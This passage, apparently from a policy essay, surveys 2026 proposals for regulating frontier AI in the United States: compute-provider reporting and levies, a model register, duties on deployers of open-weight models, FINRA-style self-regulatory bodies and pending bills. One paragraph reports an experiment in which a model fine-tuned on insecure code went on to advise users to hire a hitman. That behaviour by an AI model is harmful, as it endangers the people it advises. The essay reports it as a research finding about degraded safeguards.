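Supporters of open models object most to oversight that forbids publishing them. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) criticises repeated proposals in Congress that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release and make it a crime to upload or even download others. The article favours permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce.

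### Duties on computing providers

Bank supervisors can learn about unsupervised funds from the banks that lend to them. AI regulators could similarly use cloud companies, because many developers rent chips from them. A cloud company could report very large training jobs or refuse to host models that officials have not approved, so officials wouldn't have to find each developer themselves.

Thomas would also have computing providers fund the regulator. They would pay a percentage of their customers' spending on computing, within limits set by law, and pass the cost on to those customers. At a rate of 0.5%, a laboratory that rented $10 billion of computing would contribute $50 million, and a startup that rented $20 million would contribute $100,000. Because the rate would be the same for both, the charge would give nobody a reason to move work from a large American developer to a small one.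 It would also cover foreign and open-weight models that run on American infrastructure, and make the regulator less dependent on any one developer's money.

A developer could still rent computers abroad or buy its own. Another serious problem is that, as Koonin argues, a modest training run looks like weather forecasting, so a cloud company might have to look closely at its customers' work to tell the difference. Customers with confidential data would have good reason to object. Reporting only the largest jobs would be less intrusive, but it would miss more training runs each year as training gets cheaper.

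### A register of models

Registration is meant to help officials find out what exists. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, builds on a proposal from July 2023 by Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with a national office before deploying them in the country. They would disclose:

- the amount of computing and data used in training, and where the data came from
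- the number of parameters
- what safety tests they had run
- what they knew about the model's abilities and risks.

The model would not have to pass any test, and only the government would see the information. Developers that gave false or incomplete answers could face penalties. The original threshold was just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. Hadfield and the others chose it because officials knew least about models above it, not because models became dangerous at that level.

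Business customers would help with enforcement because they would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work in the country. A foreign developer that refused to register would therefore lose customers. If, for example, another developer discovered a danger in similar models, officials could suspend a model's registration. This would quickly stop businesses from using it, though their software might need to check the register with every request.

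Suspension, like the crisis penalty in the bank model, matters only in an emergency, and customers can prepare for it cheaply by keeping a second model ready. If that model is a downloaded copy, a suspension would move some work from a model officials can switch off to one they can't. The requirement to check the register could prevent this, but only if it also applied to copies that businesses run on their own computers. Hadfield leaves open whether it would. At the time, Hadfield thought open-weight models were too small to count as frontier models, but by December 2026 that was no longer a safe assumption.

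Registration alone would not make a model safer, just as it would not have saved Lehman. Lawmakers could combine a broad register with heavier duties for a few large companies, much as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have tied duties to a developer's size. Large companies have resisted even simple disclosure. AI Frontiers points out that they protested when the Biden administration made developers report the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave.

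### Duties on deployers

A business could avoid a costly American model by switching to a Chinese one or running an open-weight model itself. Thomas would make the businesses that offer or deploy such models responsible for them. Cloud companies, resellers and other businesses could not provide a closed foreign model until the American regulator had certified the version they offered. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

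Open-weight models would need a different arrangement, because their developers have no reason to cooperate. The supervising agency would test the models at public expense and list the ones it cleared. If a model failed, a business could propose a fix and pay for another test. Businesses that deployed a cleared model would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not altered it to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

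That declaration may be hard to make honestly. Hadfield describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples of insecure computer code, and the model then advised users to hire a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse. A company could damage a model's safeguards by accident and find out only if it tested for behaviour unrelated to its product. There are also very many altered models. AI Frontiers reports that by August 2025 developers had shared 160,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models.

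Thomas expects these rules to work better for businesses than for individuals, and argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. Businesses do seem to account for most of the use. But a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will not sign a declaration or check a list, so the rules could cover most use of open-weight models without reaching the most dangerous users. They would do more to stop business customers, and their money, from moving to developers outside the rules. In the longer term, Thomas favours Google's idea that each country should test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

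### An American FINRA for AI

Much of the American debate in 2026 was about who should administer such rules. In June Google proposed a body called a "FARO", modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a personal version in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a third, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Companies had complained about the government's improvised limits on Fable 5 and a new OpenAI model. Officials worked faster on the plan after Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

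| Proposal | Who would set standards for models | Who would supervise |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas | A private body with a majority of independent board members | A new agency in the Commerce Department |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body with a board of independent technical experts | The federal government |
| Bessent | An independent regulator, with AI companies and Wall Street firms helping to set standards | The SEC |
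| Cato Institute | Several private bodies, each for one kind of risk | The agency already responsible for that risk |

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's plan. Bessent's plan did not specify how the regulator would fund itself or what tests it would use.

Thomas would make membership in the rule-writing body compulsory for American frontier developers, so none could escape its rules by resigning. Independent board members would outnumber those from the industry by two or three, and each new independent member would need majority support from each group. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervising agency could write its own. The body's staff would audit companies throughout a model's life, and models for internal use would also have to pass safety tests, which would close much of the gap in oversight between internal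 and released models.

FINRA's own safeguards may be getting weaker. Its board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. In November it asked the SEC to allow an industry majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The change would undo a protection that followed a 1996 enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor.

The Cato Institute argues that a private regulator tends to end up under government control. When Congress let stock exchanges regulate themselves in 1934, it meant the SEC to stay in the background. The SEC's chairman later compared its powers to a shotgun kept "behind the door". By 1975 gaps in self-regulation had become clear, and Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and punishments. A private AI regulator that could block a product worth billions would face similar pressure.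 The US constitution also limits how much coercive power Congress can give a private body, so the government would have to review its important decisions. More review would reduce the speed that the private body could offer.

Cato proposes dividing the work among private bodies. One might test for cybersecurity risks under the government's cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would set the thresholds and minimum tests for all of them. Federal agencies would decide whether to punish a company or block a model. Cato acknowledges that developers might seek out the most lenient body, which would be regulatory arbitrage within the system. A common minimum would limit this, but only if CAISI kept it strict.

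Competition law is another obstacle, because a standards body would bring rival companies together to agree on limits. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats it as the main legal constraint on this kind of self-regulation. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for safety work. He suggests that, until then, the president could protect a voluntary version by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor agreements among companies.

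### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

No such regulator had legal force by early December. A June executive order stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise compulsory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). A later draft order for a self-regulatory body circulated within the administration but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

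Congress was moving towards a public regulator instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three similar bills as of December 4: a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws, although the Senate's September draft would have.

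The MONITOR Act would go furthest, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law, despite the wording of the June order. The White House had also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Compulsory approval could do a lot to keep a dangerous new model off the market. But slow approvals would have the same drawback as any mandatory delay, and could send customers to open-weight models. Adding duties on deployers would make that switch less attractive to businesses, but it would also bring many more companies under the rules.

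### The case against a wider perimeter

Developers of open models sometimes can't follow rules designed for closed models, because they can't monitor or recall copies of the models they release. AI Frontiers warns of a "regulatory cliff", where open models grow past a threshold and their developers face uncertain liability with no clear way to comply.

An open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations is below the EU's threshold, but a successor trained with about a fifth more computing, 1.1 × 10^25 operations, falls into the strictest tier. A developer might stop at the smaller model or keep the larger one private. If many did so, researchers and businesses would depend more on a few large companies, and would have fewer models they could inspect, adapt or use without sending anyone their data.

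Some of the article's evidence is out of date. The article said in August 2025, a year before the tests of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities, that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. But its point about what open developers can control still holds, and it suggests giving them duties they can carry out before they publish a model, such as outside tests and a written explanation of the decision to publish. The article accepts both duties if necessary, along with sharing the test results with government institutes, so the two sides are closer on testing than on bans.

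Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry instead of the public, is a danger whether the perimeter is narrow or wide. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy prefers a narrow one that leaves out startups using someone else's model and researchers experimenting with open systems. But he points out that FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, while an AI version might begin with only a handful, each with far more influence. With a wider perimeter, those companies could end up writing rules for their smaller rivals. Hoefer would therefore bar members from setting the perimeter and end any compulsory system after five years unless Congress voted to renew it.

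Governments also have too few experts to supervise many developers closely. The Federal Reserve's largest supervisory teams have 20 people. With teams of that size, supervising five AI developers would take 100 people and cost $100 million a year if each earned $1 million, Thomas's benchmark for top engineers. Supervising 500 developers in the same way would take 10,000 people and cost $10 billion a year.

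Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have suggested sharing this work between the government and private regulators. The government would set the required result, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license competing private regulators to work out the detailed requirements and test the models. Each developer would choose its regulator, so a lenient one could attract customers, as Cato fears with its own plan. The government would need enough expertise to notice a lenient regulator and withdraw its licence, but it would have far fewer organisations to watch.
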